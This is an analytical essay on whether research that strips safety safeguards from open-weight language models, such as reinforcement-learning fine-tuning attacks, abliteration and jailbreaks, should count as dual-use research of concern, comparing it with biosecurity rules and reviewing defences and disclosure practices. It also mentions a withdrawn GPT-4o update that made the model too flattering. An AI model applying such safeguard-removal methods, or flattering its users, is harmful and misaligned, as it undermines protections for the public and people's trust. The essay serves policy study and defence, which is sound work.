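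Grinbaum and Adomaitis reject the widest sense of "dual use", which would include kitchen knives, and ask for a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. They don't want to ban the research. They think the label could lead to voluntary commitments, and they value it partly as a sign that politicians take AI seriously. They concede that biology's guidelines relied on words such as "credible" and "plausible", which working scientists could hardly apply.

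Andreas Brenneis, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, borrows biology's procedures more than its definition. Because AI is hard to govern, Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, wants researchers to consider misuse early, through risk assessments, checklists and pre-registration (recording a study's plan before starting it). Research ethics committees would also review AI projects, as they do in medicine. NSABB became involved late in the H5N1 dispute, which supports this emphasis on timing. A checklist can include broad questions because researchers on most projects will answer them quickly and carry on, but a label that might lead someone to withhold results needs a much narrower test.

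### When biology asked the same question about software

Biologists have faced a similar problem with computer models. On 3 and 4 April 2025, about 250 people from universities, companies, government and journals attended a workshop on publishing biological research done "in silico", or on a computer. According to the summary of the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), policies written for laboratories are not effective guides for assessing computational studies.

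Many participants noted that a computational model often poses no risk alone, but may become a concern when someone combines it with other tools or data, or uses it to make something in a laboratory. Laboratory work usually still takes specialised knowledge and equipment. In closing remarks, Alex John London said that some participants considered the risks lower than in physical research, and that many thought existing biosecurity frameworks might not fully apply. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted open science by default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. These views come from people who know biology's rules well, and they fairly represent the case against copying those rules into AI.

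Other participants thought much of the old framework could still be useful. According to the National Academies, some suggested that reviewers pay particular attention to software that could make a pathogen more virulent or transmissible, as they would with a laboratory experiment.

James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, described a project much like a safeguard-removal study. DNA companies screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. In a pilot project with Microsoft, the industry found that AI tools could alter protein sequences enough to get past some screening systems. The researchers wanted to publish the weakness so that others could fix it. Their reviewers disagreed widely about the danger, and Diggans said that in such reviews information tends to get cut until the most cautious person is satisfied. He concluded that the field needed more formal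 norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard.

Biologists had been using their definition for almost 20 years by then, and experts still disagreed about how to apply it to software. Applying it to fine-tuning is harder in one respect, because a method like GRPO has no subject matter that would point a reviewer to a specific misuse, such as designing a toxin with a protein model.

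### Foreseeing misuse

The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy uses a "non-trivial likelihood" standard, which excludes results that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". This partly addresses the possible objection that the premise about foresight excludes nothing, since people can imagine a bad use for anything.

A detailed method for removing safeguards easily meets this standard, and a model altered this way meets it too. A team that removes safeguards sets out to make a model comply with dangerous requests and reports how well it succeeded, whereas the mousepox team did not expect its result.

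A general algorithm meets the definition only in a weak sense. Any expert who read about GRPO in 2024 could have predicted that someone would eventually misuse it, but would have had little reason to think that the paper itself provided a means of causing serious harm.

Whether a fine-tuning recipe meets the definition doesn't depend on the researchers' motives. Many people who study safeguard removal want to warn developers, and that matters when judging them, but their code works equally well for someone who wants to misuse it. The bioethicist Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, argues that focusing on researchers' intentions overlooks the harm that arises as research circulates and others repurpose it. The US definition is consistent with this, because it has always been about legitimate work that someone else might misuse.

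### What "directly" requires

The 2024 policy replaced "directly" with "no, or only minor, modification". One way to apply that phrase is to list everything a reader would have to add before the publication could be used to do harm.

Someone who has a general algorithm or training software still has to add a harmful aim and a way of scoring answers that serves it. Someone who knows only the finding has to add a method. Someone with working code needs a copy of the model and a machine to train it on, and someone with the altered weights needs only a machine that can run them.

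A good objection to excluding the algorithm from the definition so readily is that replacing one reward with another in GRPO may take only a few lines of code, which is arguably a minor modification.

The change is only a few lines long, but those lines contain everything that makes the training harmful. Length is a poor test, since a person can turn an email program into a tool for fraud by typing three sentences. A better test is whether the reader still has to solve a problem that the publication left open. One such problem is finding a training score that leads the model to give useful help instead of confident nonsense, and a dedicated safeguard-removal study may have already solved much of it.

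The workshop participants compared this to a 3D printer that can make guns. If we extend the comparison, the general algorithm is the printer, the working code is the design file for a gun, and the altered model is the gun. But the participants drew a different lesson. According to the National Academies, several worried that judging a general tool by its intended use misses risks its makers never thought of. That is a reason to watch how people use general tools, but a definition limited to direct misuse deliberately excludes them.

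Language models can help inexperienced people with the steps that a general paper leaves out. As the models improve, a general algorithm will come closer to being directly usable. But a model that could turn a general paper into a working attack could probably produce the attack without the paper, in which case the paper would add very little.

"Directly" is also hard to apply to the step from an altered model to harm. The model can answer questions about a pathogen, but someone still has to do the laboratory work before anyone becomes ill. If the word ruled out all skilled work between publication and harm, altered weights would fail the test for biological weapons. So would Fouchier's H5N1 paper, because only a trained virologist could have made the virus. Yet NSABB's minority called that paper "immediately and directly enabling."

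A consistent reading of the definition would allow misuse to require skilled work but not further research. Under that reading, altered weights meet the definition if their answers are good enough for a capable person to follow. They meet it more easily for cyberattacks, where the model's answer may be a program that the attacker can simply run.

### How severe the harm could be

Since 2012, the US policy definition has required a threat with broad consequences. Much of what Grinbaum and Adomaitis list, such as phishing and toxic language, would not qualify if judged one case at a time. A very large cyberattack could qualify, because the 2026 policy counts substantial harm to the economy or national security.

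Removing safeguards teaches a model nothing new, so the possible harm depends on what the model already knows. Some people conclude that a recipe becomes more dangerous as open models improve. For example, suppose a model refuses 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and none after the recipe removes its safeguards. If the model is weak and gives usable answers to 10% of the requests it accepts, the attacker goes from 0.5 usable answers per 100 requests to 10, a gain of 9.5. If it is stronger and gives usable answers to 60%, the attacker goes from 3 to 60, a gain of 57.

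*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that in two families of open models, the gap in estimated dangerous capability between versions with their safeguards intact and versions with them removed grew with model size. A reviewer who judged a recipe only by the models available at the time could therefore badly underestimate its danger.

Critics can accept this arithmetic and still deny that the recipe is responsible for the increase. They can attribute the additional answers to the developer who trained a better model and released its weights, since any other working method would have unlocked the same answers. If an attacker already has 12 working methods, a better model does not make a thirteenth any more useful. On this view, review should happen before a developer releases a model, which is when OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

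The disagreement depends on whether old methods keep working on new models. So far they mostly have, even on the specially hardened models that Hossain and colleagues tested. If developers learn to build models that resist known attacks, the first recipe to defeat the new defences would make a great deal of dangerous knowledge available at once. The risk from a particular recipe grows with open models only if the recipe works on them and the alternatives fail or work clearly worse.

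A judgement about severity should therefore name the models involved. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that even the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ so much in capability and risk that one label should not cover them all. A method that works only on a small mathematics model fails the severity test, but it might pass if it worked on the strongest open model available.

### What was already available

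*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites several demonstrations of safeguard removal that predate the reinforcement-learning studies of 2025 and 2026. Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safeguards with a few hostile examples, and Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service. An attacker would therefore learn almost nothing new from another report that safeguards can be reversed.

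A detailed method adds something if it improves on other methods in a way that matters to attackers, for example by working on a model that resisted them, doing less damage to the model's abilities, or needing less money, skill or data. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for example answers, but there is little evidence that it works much better than other methods. How much an altered model adds depends heavily on timing. It could add a great deal if it is the first altered version of a much stronger model, but it adds practically nothing if many altered versions of an old model already exist.

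OpenAI used the same kind of reasoning when it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues explain that they relied more on the comparison with existing models than in earlier OpenAI releases because no one can do much once the weights are out. That step is debatable, since a permanent release also gives a developer more reason to worry about the total harm the model could do.

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models. It recommended that the government build its ability to monitor them and to act as they became more capable. The models it considered were much weaker than today's.

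Danger can build up through many small additions. Wallace and colleagues saw this weakness in comparing each release with existing models, and the premise about availability shares it. One participant in the National Academies workshop suggested that if an earlier study shows how to get from A to B, and a new one shows how to get from B to C, a reviewer should ask whether it is dangerous to be able to get from A to C. In fine-tuning, one paper might make it cheap to train very large models, and another might describe a way of removing safeguards that had been practical only on small ones. Together they could let many more people remove the safeguards from the strongest open models.

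Reviewers can deal with this by judging each publication alongside everything already public. The paper that completes the chain then gets all the scrutiny. This is hard on researchers who may have contributed the smallest part, but their part is the only one that anyone can still withhold.

### Results for the five kinds of publication

| What someone publishes | Foreseeable misuse? | Directly usable? | Severe, broad harm? | Adds to what is available? | Meets all four? |
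|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General algorithm | Only as with any general tool | No, the reader supplies the harmful aim | Not by itself | Little, since other methods exist | No |
| Training software and cost-cutting methods | Only as with any general tool | No, for the same reason | Not by itself | Sometimes, by making large models cheaper to train | No |
| Finding that training can reverse safeguards | Yes | No, the method is missing | Not by itself | Almost nothing by now | No |
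| Detailed method or working code | Yes | Yes, or nearly | Depends on the strongest model it works on | Usually little, but a lot if it defeats a defence that had held | Sometimes |
| Altered model | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model | A lot if it is the first version of a much stronger model, otherwise little | Sometimes |

Both "sometimes" entries depend on which models and methods are already public, so an assessment may be wrong a few months later.

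### Three hard cases

Suppose a team publishes a method for training models in mathematics that also cuts the cost of all fine-tuning by 90%. The method might help attackers more than a paper on safeguard removal would, because computing cost is one of the few remaining obstacles to altering the largest models. Yet it fails the directness test, because the reader still has to supply the harmful aim.

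A rule broad enough to cover this paper would also cover a large share of ordinary engineering, so leaving the paper out may not be a flaw in the definition. The July 2026 policy has a comparable gap in biology, since none of its seven outcomes covers research that makes DNA cheaper to manufacture. Instead, an international consortium of more than 40 companies follows voluntary guidance on checking customers and the sequences they order. People can fine-tune an open model on their own machines, so there is no order for a company to check.

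The second case is a benchmark, or standard test, that includes attacks so that developers can try out their defences. The toolkit from Dombrowski and colleagues, for example, packages existing ways of removing safeguards with tests of the resulting model, so that developers can see what they would risk by releasing the weights. The team left the answers to its dangerous test questions out of the data because it considered them an information hazard. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, advice for students on its biosecurity course, warns that tests of dangerous biological knowledge help developers find and limit a dangerous ability but could also help a malicious person work out which model is most useful.

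Such a collection contains working code, so it is foreseeably and directly usable despite its defensive purpose. It is harder to judge whether it adds anything when all of its attacks are already public. On a similar point, some workshop participants considered code repositories especially risky because people can copy and adapt the contents so quickly, while others replied that much of the code is messy and takes real effort to make usable. If the latter are right, a well-maintained collection does add something, because its makers have already put in that effort. A collection that worked reliably on the strongest open models would be a serious candidate for the label, though one made up of old attacks on weak models would still fail on severity.

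Training a model in biology is the hardest case, because the researchers may be adding to what the model can do. A university might train a model to find mistakes in laboratory protocols so that students waste fewer materials. OpenAI's team trained gpt-oss for the same skill while playing the part of an attacker. Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model for harmless abilities, such as general science, could also increase its dangerous ones.

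The researchers who retrained gpt-oss also note that building some of their training datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. A university that published a comparable dataset would give novices something they could not easily make themselves, so the research itself would contribute to the danger. There is still only weak evidence that such training achieves much, since the retrained model remained worse than experts at finding the mistakes.

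Leaving out the sensitive material can make a model less useful. The company EvolutionaryScale excluded millions of viral sequences from the training data of its protein model ESM-3. The company's Nick Sofroniew told the workshop that this made the model worse at some tasks, such as predicting viral fitness, and less valuable to scientists who study viruses or develop vaccines.

Of the three cases, biology training best fits the original definition, at least when the skill is close to an outcome biologists already worry about, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. A reviewer could ask the model's developers almost the same questions they would ask a laboratory. Biology training also looks the most like ordinary, useful science.

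### How pathogens and software differ

A virus can spread from a single laboratory accident to people who never chose to be involved, whereas recipes and altered models spread when people decide to copy them. Much of biosafety policy exists to prevent accidental escapes and is therefore of little use here, but biology's experience with deliberate misuse still applies.

Software looks riskier than a virus in how easily it can be copied. A virus sample needs a freezer, careful shipping and often a permit, while a copy of an altered model costs almost nothing. This comparison is slightly unfair, because a paper about a virus is also free to copy. But a reader who copied the H5N1 methods would still have needed a high-containment laboratory and years of training to make the virus, while someone who copies an altered model already has the finished product.

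Someone who wants to make a biological weapon with the help of an altered model still has to obtain materials and carry out difficult laboratory work, so controls on DNA orders hinder this person too. A cyberattack may involve no physical step at all. Biology's rules are based on the assumption that anyone using a dangerous idea will need a laboratory at some point, which is often untrue for software.

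Osterholm's point that nobody can take back a publication applies to software too. *Beyond the Binary* notes that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A company can withdraw a closed model or repair its safeguards, but removing an altered model from a website does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. The damage may extend to closed models, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers could study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

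Altered models go out of date. A 2024 model with its safeguards removed is of little use to an attacker who can get a far better one from 2026, while a dangerous virus may stay dangerous for decades. A fine-tuning method can stay useful longer than any model made with it if it still works on the next generation of models.

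## Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

The four criteria leave out people who build safeguards. They read the same papers as attackers, and a paper that shows how a safeguard fails may help them build a better one. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to compare how much publication helps attackers and defenders.

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It then released the model gradually and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for privately warning a program's maker about a flaw before publishing it. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University published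 their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was pointless, and one of them noted that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides were relying too heavily on a field where publication usually helps defenders.

### What decides the balance

How much a publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would work out the knowledge themselves or learn it from each other anyway. It also depends on whether they have the skill to use what is published, and how much work remains before they can. Even knowledge meant for defence can help attackers, because the design of a detection system may show them how to avoid detection.

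Publication matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Redacting the H5N1 papers would have hindered these people. The zone is different for each part of a publication. A new idea matters most to strong researchers who had nearly reached it. Code matters to weaker ones, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights matter to anyone who couldn't afford the training.

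The same questions apply to defenders. A warning doesn't help a company that already knows about the problem or has nobody who can work on it. Defenders also need a fix, and some weaknesses are so basic to a system that no small change will remove them. The fix also has to reach everyone who is exposed. A company can repair its own website for all its users at once, but replacing a faulty lock in every building takes years.

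The framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. Shevlane and Dafoe leave benefits to science or the economy for a separate judgement, and those benefits could make a paper worth publishing even if it makes misuse somewhat more likely.

### Software, viruses and safeguards

Software flaws are close to the ideal case for publication. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also find plenty of flaws without help. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system. Research on a dangerous virus may not lead to any protection at all, since every attempt to make a vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV, has failed.

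Shevlane and Dafoe did not discuss safeguard removal, but their questions are easy to apply to it.

| Question | Software flaw | Pathogen | Safeguard removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because new flaws turn up constantly | Seldom, outside skilled laboratories | Usually, because other methods are public |
| Could they use it? | Often, once someone has written the code | Only with a laboratory and training | Yes, with working code, though the largest models need costly hardware |
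| Can defenders produce a fix? | Usually within weeks | Sometimes, after months or years | Only partly so far |
| Can the fix reach everyone exposed? | Usually, through automatic updates | Slowly, one vaccination at a time | Only in future models and on hosted services |
| Can defenders detect misuse? | Sometimes | Sometimes, through disease surveillance | Not on a private computer |

In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be hard to defend against mainly because it exploits social habits. Criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with a risk of misuse would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. Safeguard removal is hard to defend against for a simpler reason. Developers can't reach the copies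 of a model that need fixing.

### Waiting for a patch

A researcher who finds a software flaw can protect people by waiting 90 days to publish it, because the company can use that time to repair copies already in use. The same delay doesn't make downloaded model weights any safer, because the developer can't repair them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a closed model, too flattering. It couldn't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI released a hardened version, careful users might switch, but an attacker would keep the old one.

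Delaying publication can still protect models that don't exist yet. A developer who hears privately about a new method could test the next model against it, change the training, or decide to keep the strongest version closed. Developers can also release a model in stages, beginning with a small group of users, to learn about new attacks before releasing the weights. These steps take longer than writing a software patch because some of the changes have to be made during training. They also work only if somebody knows how to build a defence and the warning reaches every developer who is about to release a strong model.

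Companies that rent out training can use a patch straight away. Thinking Machines, for example, runs a service called Tinker, where customers supply the questions and scores and the company's machines do the training. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, used it to remove a model's safeguards for about $20, and then designed a defence for services of this kind. The provider mixes a few deliberately harmful answers with the model's own and sends them all to the customer's scoring program. It then calculates

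difference = mean score of the planted answers − mean score of the model's answers

If the difference is zero or more, the customer is probably rewarding harm, so the provider reverses the scores, which trains the model away from harm. Huang and colleagues tested this check on their own copy of such a service, using small models and a mix of hostile training and ordinary tasks. Across three ordinary tasks, the check cut the average harmfulness score from 49.7% to 14.5%, and the models learned the tasks about as well as they did without it. An attacker who knew about the check and tried to disguise the scores got past it more often, but not reliably.

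The check works only when the provider runs the training, so it doesn't cover weights that someone trains on their own machine. The measurements on Tinker used gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download. Fixing the service would therefore mostly inconvenience an attacker, though for the largest models the rented hardware is a large part of what an attacker needs.

### A simple model of the added harm

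A rough formula shows how much depends on what attackers already have:

added harm = N × (1 − a) × h − B

N is the number of people who would use the method to cause harm, and a is the chance that such a person already has an equivalent method. Each would cause an average harm of h with the method, and B is the harm that better defences prevent because of the publication.

The numbers that follow are purely illustrative. Suppose N is 1,000, h is 1 unit of harm and B is 50 units.

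| Chance that an attacker already has a method | People who gain one | Harm they cause | Harm averted | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 50 | +450 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| 99% | 10 | 10 | 50 | −40 |

With these numbers, publication reduces harm once availability passes 95%. At 95%, the 50 people who gain a method cause as much harm as the defences avert.

If nearly every attacker already has a method, publishing it has little effect, but that alone doesn't mean it helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders have probably heard of the method too, so another paper will teach them little. If B, the benefit to defenders, is only 5 units, publication at 99% availability does 10 units of harm and 5 of good, for a small net harm of 5 units.

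Rare disasters can matter even more. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 people would each cause 1 unit of harm and the last would cause 10,000. Average harm per person rises to about 11 units, and with B back at 50, publication at 99% availability adds about 60 units of harm instead of preventing 40. The formula also multiplies averages, which is correct only if the most dangerous people are as likely as anyone else to lack a method. They may be more likely to have one already, because they tend to be better equipped.

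Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set aside the common argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose ten teams find the same method when 500 of 1,000 attackers already have one. Each team expects the other nine to publish, so it assumes 99% of attackers will have a method anyway and counts only 10 who would gain from its own paper. If all ten teams publish on this reasoning, 500 attackers gain.

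Shevlane and Dafoe would also disregard the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. That is harder to accept for safeguard removal, because researchers can agree not to publish something new, but they can't withdraw methods and models that people have been downloading for years. The estimate of a should therefore include those methods and models, but not papers that other teams might publish next month.

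### How many attackers already have a method

Nobody has measured *a* for safeguard removal, but it must be high for ordinary open-weight models, since thousands of altered models are available to download. It may be fairly high even for models that developers have hardened against fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested attacks that involve no fine-tuning. One of them, abliteration, raised the success rate on one collection of harmful requests from 2% to 73% against a hardened version of Llama 3.1. An attacker who faces a defence against fine-tuning can therefore often use an older method instead.

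Several groups also came up with using reinforcement learning as an attack at about the same time. Cao (2025) described it in May in *Fight Fire with Fire*. In August, OpenAI published its study of gpt-oss, and Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) reported in *Token Buncher* that reinforcement learning broke safeguards more effectively than imitation for the same computing budget. Studies by Liu and colleagues and by Microsoft followed, and Huang and colleagues cite four concurrent studies.

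These discoveries weren't fully independent. Cao credits another researcher's post about the possible harms of reinforcement learning, and Feng and colleagues cite both OpenAI's study and an earlier preliminary experiment. Still, that they came so close together suggests that the attack was a fairly obvious next step once GRPO became popular, and that it would have been delayed by months at most if any one team had not published.

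Attackers may not find such methods as quickly as researchers, though. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many people could rebuild code from a paper without being able to come up with the idea behind it. Cao worked as an independent researcher, so the discovery didn't require a large laboratory, but it did require knowledge of the field. Near-simultaneous discovery is good evidence that skilled attackers could have found the method on their own, but weak evidence that less skilled ones could, since they need working code or a finished model.

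Defenders can also discover attacks on their own. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to attack its own model within months of Cao's paper, so the largest developers probably gained little from its warning. Smaller developers and academic researchers may have gained more.

### How well the defences hold

How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they can turn what they learn into a working defence. Cao presented a defence, called reward neutralization, along with the attack. It trains a model to answer dangerous requests with very short refusals. These give an attacker's scoring system nothing to reward, and GRPO learns nothing when all the scores are equal. After 200 steps of hostile training, three defended models scored between 0 and 2 on a harmfulness scale of 0 to 10, while the undefended ones scored between 7.3 and 9.

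The test covered only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two subject areas, with 20 new requests in each, and Cao trained the defence separately for each area. The scores are also a poor guide to how useful an answer is. In one pair of answers from late in the hostile training, the undefended model rambled about "highly unstable" compounds without giving usable instructions, and the defended model produced a meaningless fragment.

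Later work has neither confirmed nor refuted the result. Casper and colleagues list Cao's method among approaches that no benchmark has thoroughly compared. The larger tests by Hossain and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues used other defences.

TokenBuncher, a defence by Feng and colleagues, uses a similar idea. Reinforcement learning needs varied answers to choose from, so TokenBuncher trains the model to answer dangerous requests in almost the same way every time. It also adds a little noise, which is harmless in normal use but should turn the output into gibberish if an attacker forces the model away from its usual answer. In one test of a 7-billion-parameter model, hostile training with GRPO raised the share of harmful answers to 79%. The share was between 57% and 75% with four earlier defences, and 0.3% with TokenBuncher. The defence held for 500 steps and reduced the model's ordinary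 ability very little.

These results come from the defence's own designers, who found some gaps. Harmful answers rose to about 14% when the attacker's requests were very different from those in the defence's training data. Extra training on similar requests closed that gap, but a developer can't anticipate every kind. An attacker can also begin with imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues found that this damaged the model's abilities, but they warn that their defence is no "silver bullet".

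Other defences have done badly in outside tests. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models and attacked all 21 resulting models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the unprotected level on two of the models. Two others cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70. The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack, where one, after careful tuning, reduced the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore help against accidental damage and low-effort attacks.

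In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if the attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to four models and ran three versions of the same supervised attack on each combination, making 72 runs. In every run the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, and some models lost general ability as they became more harmful.

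Zloczower and colleagues argue that attackers have an advantage because a developer has to choose a defence before releasing the weights, and the attacker can then decide how long to train. Casper and colleagues note that designers often report that their defences resist thousands of steps of hostile training, while the best result in outside tests is several hundred. Even if a defence lasted for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome it.

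### Leaving the knowledge out

Another approach is to give the model little dangerous knowledge to unlock. In the formula, this lowers h, the harm each person can cause, whether or not they have a method. Casper and colleagues review several attempts to filter dangerous material out of pretraining data. One team, led by Kyle O'Brien, filtered out material on biological threats, using less than 1% as much computing power as the training. The resulting models resisted thousands of steps of later fine-tuning. By contrast, OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's pretraining data made little difference to the model's biology scores.

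The details of the filters may explain the difference, but developers publish too little about them for anyone to be sure. Filtering seems to work better on whole fields of technical knowledge than on narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien's filter also removed many harmless documents. This problem is worse in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

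O'Brien's team found that their filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the answer. This might not help a novice who doesn't know which text to look for, but many models can now search the web themselves.

Where filtering works, recipes for removing refusals matter less, and datasets that teach the missing biology matter more.

### What another attack paper is worth

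Much of what outsiders know about these defences comes from people who attacked them. Zloczower and colleagues describe an earlier study in which changes as small as a different random seed overturned the conclusions about two defences. Without published attacks and code, developers might still believe the designers' original claims, and one of them might release a dangerous model as a result. This is probably the best security argument for openness. Casper and colleagues also consider openness about research, methods and evaluations essential to managing the risks of open weights.

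The argument supports some attack papers much more than others. *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 essay, argues that most new papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals without changing its weights) only exploit a known weakness a little better. It compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for slightly higher scores. Researchers still test models with GCG, an early automated jailbreak, and ignore its marginally improved successors.

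The essay cites research on buffer overflows as a better example. A buffer overflow is a software flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. After a famous early paper showed how to exploit the flaw, security researchers didn't publish hundreds of variations. The later papers that mattered either described a fundamentally new kind of attack or offered a defence.

The essay is about scientific value rather than danger, but a paper that teaches little also has a small B. By the essay's standard, the first studies of reinforcement learning attacks were worth publishing because they showed that defences built against imitation didn't stop these attacks. Another paper that reported a success rate a few points higher on the same unprotected models would be hard to justify, and releasing its code would be even harder to justify, since defenders already have plenty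 of attacks to test with.

Novelty isn't quite the right test, though. Zloczower and colleagues ran an ordinary attack for longer, and the result was informative because people had thought the defences worked. According to the essay, anyone who proposes a defence should also meet a high standard of evidence, and old attacks can help supply that evidence. The difficult case is an attack that breaks a defence that released models already depend on. Developers would need the details to protect their next models, but attackers could use them immediately on models they had already downloaded.

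## How AI researchers disclose such findings now

Researchers who find a way to remove a model's safeguards mostly decide for themselves how much to publish. Four teams that published related work in 2025 and 2026 made quite different choices.

OpenAI disclosed the least. Wallace and colleagues considered whether their paper on gpt-oss might teach attackers something, and concluded that the benefits of being open about the process outweighed the risk because they had shared only high-level details. OpenAI confirms in its model card that it is not releasing the altered versions it made. The paper still discloses a fair amount, since it names the public biology datasets the team used and briefly describes the company's own.

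Microsoft (2026) published a research paper and, on 9 February, a post on its security blog that explains the method to a general audience. The post names all 15 language models, includes the training prompt, and reports that a similar attack worked on an image generator. The only thing it obscures is part of an explicit picture. It doesn't mention releasing code or warning the models' developers beforehand. In the post, Microsoft urges companies that adapt models to test safety as well as ability whenever they do so.

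Liu and colleagues released their code but said they would not release the harmful models they had trained. They took all their harmful prompts from public safety tests. They accept in their ethics section that such work is inherently dual-use, but argue that developers need to know about a weakness before they can build countermeasures. They also compare several versions of the method and report which worked best, which saves readers some trial and error. Withholding the models therefore protects less than it seems to, because the people it stops, who can run a model but not train one, can already download an abliterated model.

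Hossain and colleagues released the most. Their open-source toolkit combines attacks, defences and tests, and a single script can run an attack and score the result. They built it because each team designing a defence had tested it against different attacks and measured success differently. The toolkit includes working versions of seven defences, so developers can use it to harden a model as well as to break one.

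| Team | Method | Code | Altered models | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues (OpenAI) | Outline only | None | Kept private | Openness about the process is worth the small risk |
| Microsoft | Paper and public post | None mentioned in the post | None mentioned in the post | Teams overestimate how well safeguards survive further training |
| Liu and colleagues | Full description | Public | Kept private | Developers need to know in order to respond |
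| Hossain and colleagues | Full description | Public toolkit | Users make their own | Nobody could compare defences fairly |

The OpenAI team had the most capable model and disclosed the least, which fits the criterion of severity. This may be partly a coincidence, because OpenAI had used its own training software and had commercial reasons to keep it private anyway.

### Leaving out details

Omitting the method protects against people who could follow instructions but couldn't work out the method themselves. It fails when the missing part is easy to guess, as influenza experts said it was in the redacted H5N1 papers.

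The basic idea was already public despite OpenAI's omission, because Cao had published a similar attack three months earlier. Liu and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's study as evidence of the danger, posted their own full method in October 2025, two months after that study appeared. OpenAI withheld mainly the engineering details needed to retrain a model of 117 billion parameters without damaging it. Few outsiders could have used those details, but those few have the most computing power.

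Leaving out details also makes the research less useful to defenders. Someone designing a new defence can test it against the attack by Liu and colleagues but not against OpenAI's.

### Warning developers first

A researcher can tell the affected companies about a weakness and wait before telling anyone else. Microsoft did this with Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that worked on models from several companies. It told the other providers, added a filter to the models it hosts and updated its Copilot assistants before it described the technique publicly. Each fix was on a company's own servers, so customers were protected without doing anything.

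The 15 models in Microsoft's study were a harder case because six developers had made them, and advance notice could have helped only with those developers' next models. Notice also works badly when the list of people to warn is long or incomplete, because someone on it might leak the finding and people left off it stay exposed.

Delay helps only if defenders can use the time, and a cryptography case from December 2026 shows what that can look like.

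### Withheld methods in cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening safeguards so that customers and staff can't use their models to develop similar attacks.

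The public had learned three days earlier that something was wrong. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. In the notice, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA credited AI companies with responsibly disclosing discoveries that affect systems now in use. British officials confirmed that the discovery existed and saw "no immediate threat".

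Delaying disclosure is useful here because a replacement already exists, and more systems move out of danger each month that the methods stay secret. The new US standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, and many organisations were already planning to adopt them. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that operators of national security systems already faced a deadline of 1 January. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

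A bank can also replace its encryption without knowing how the old kind fails, but a developer who wants to harden a model against an attack usually has to train it against a similar one.

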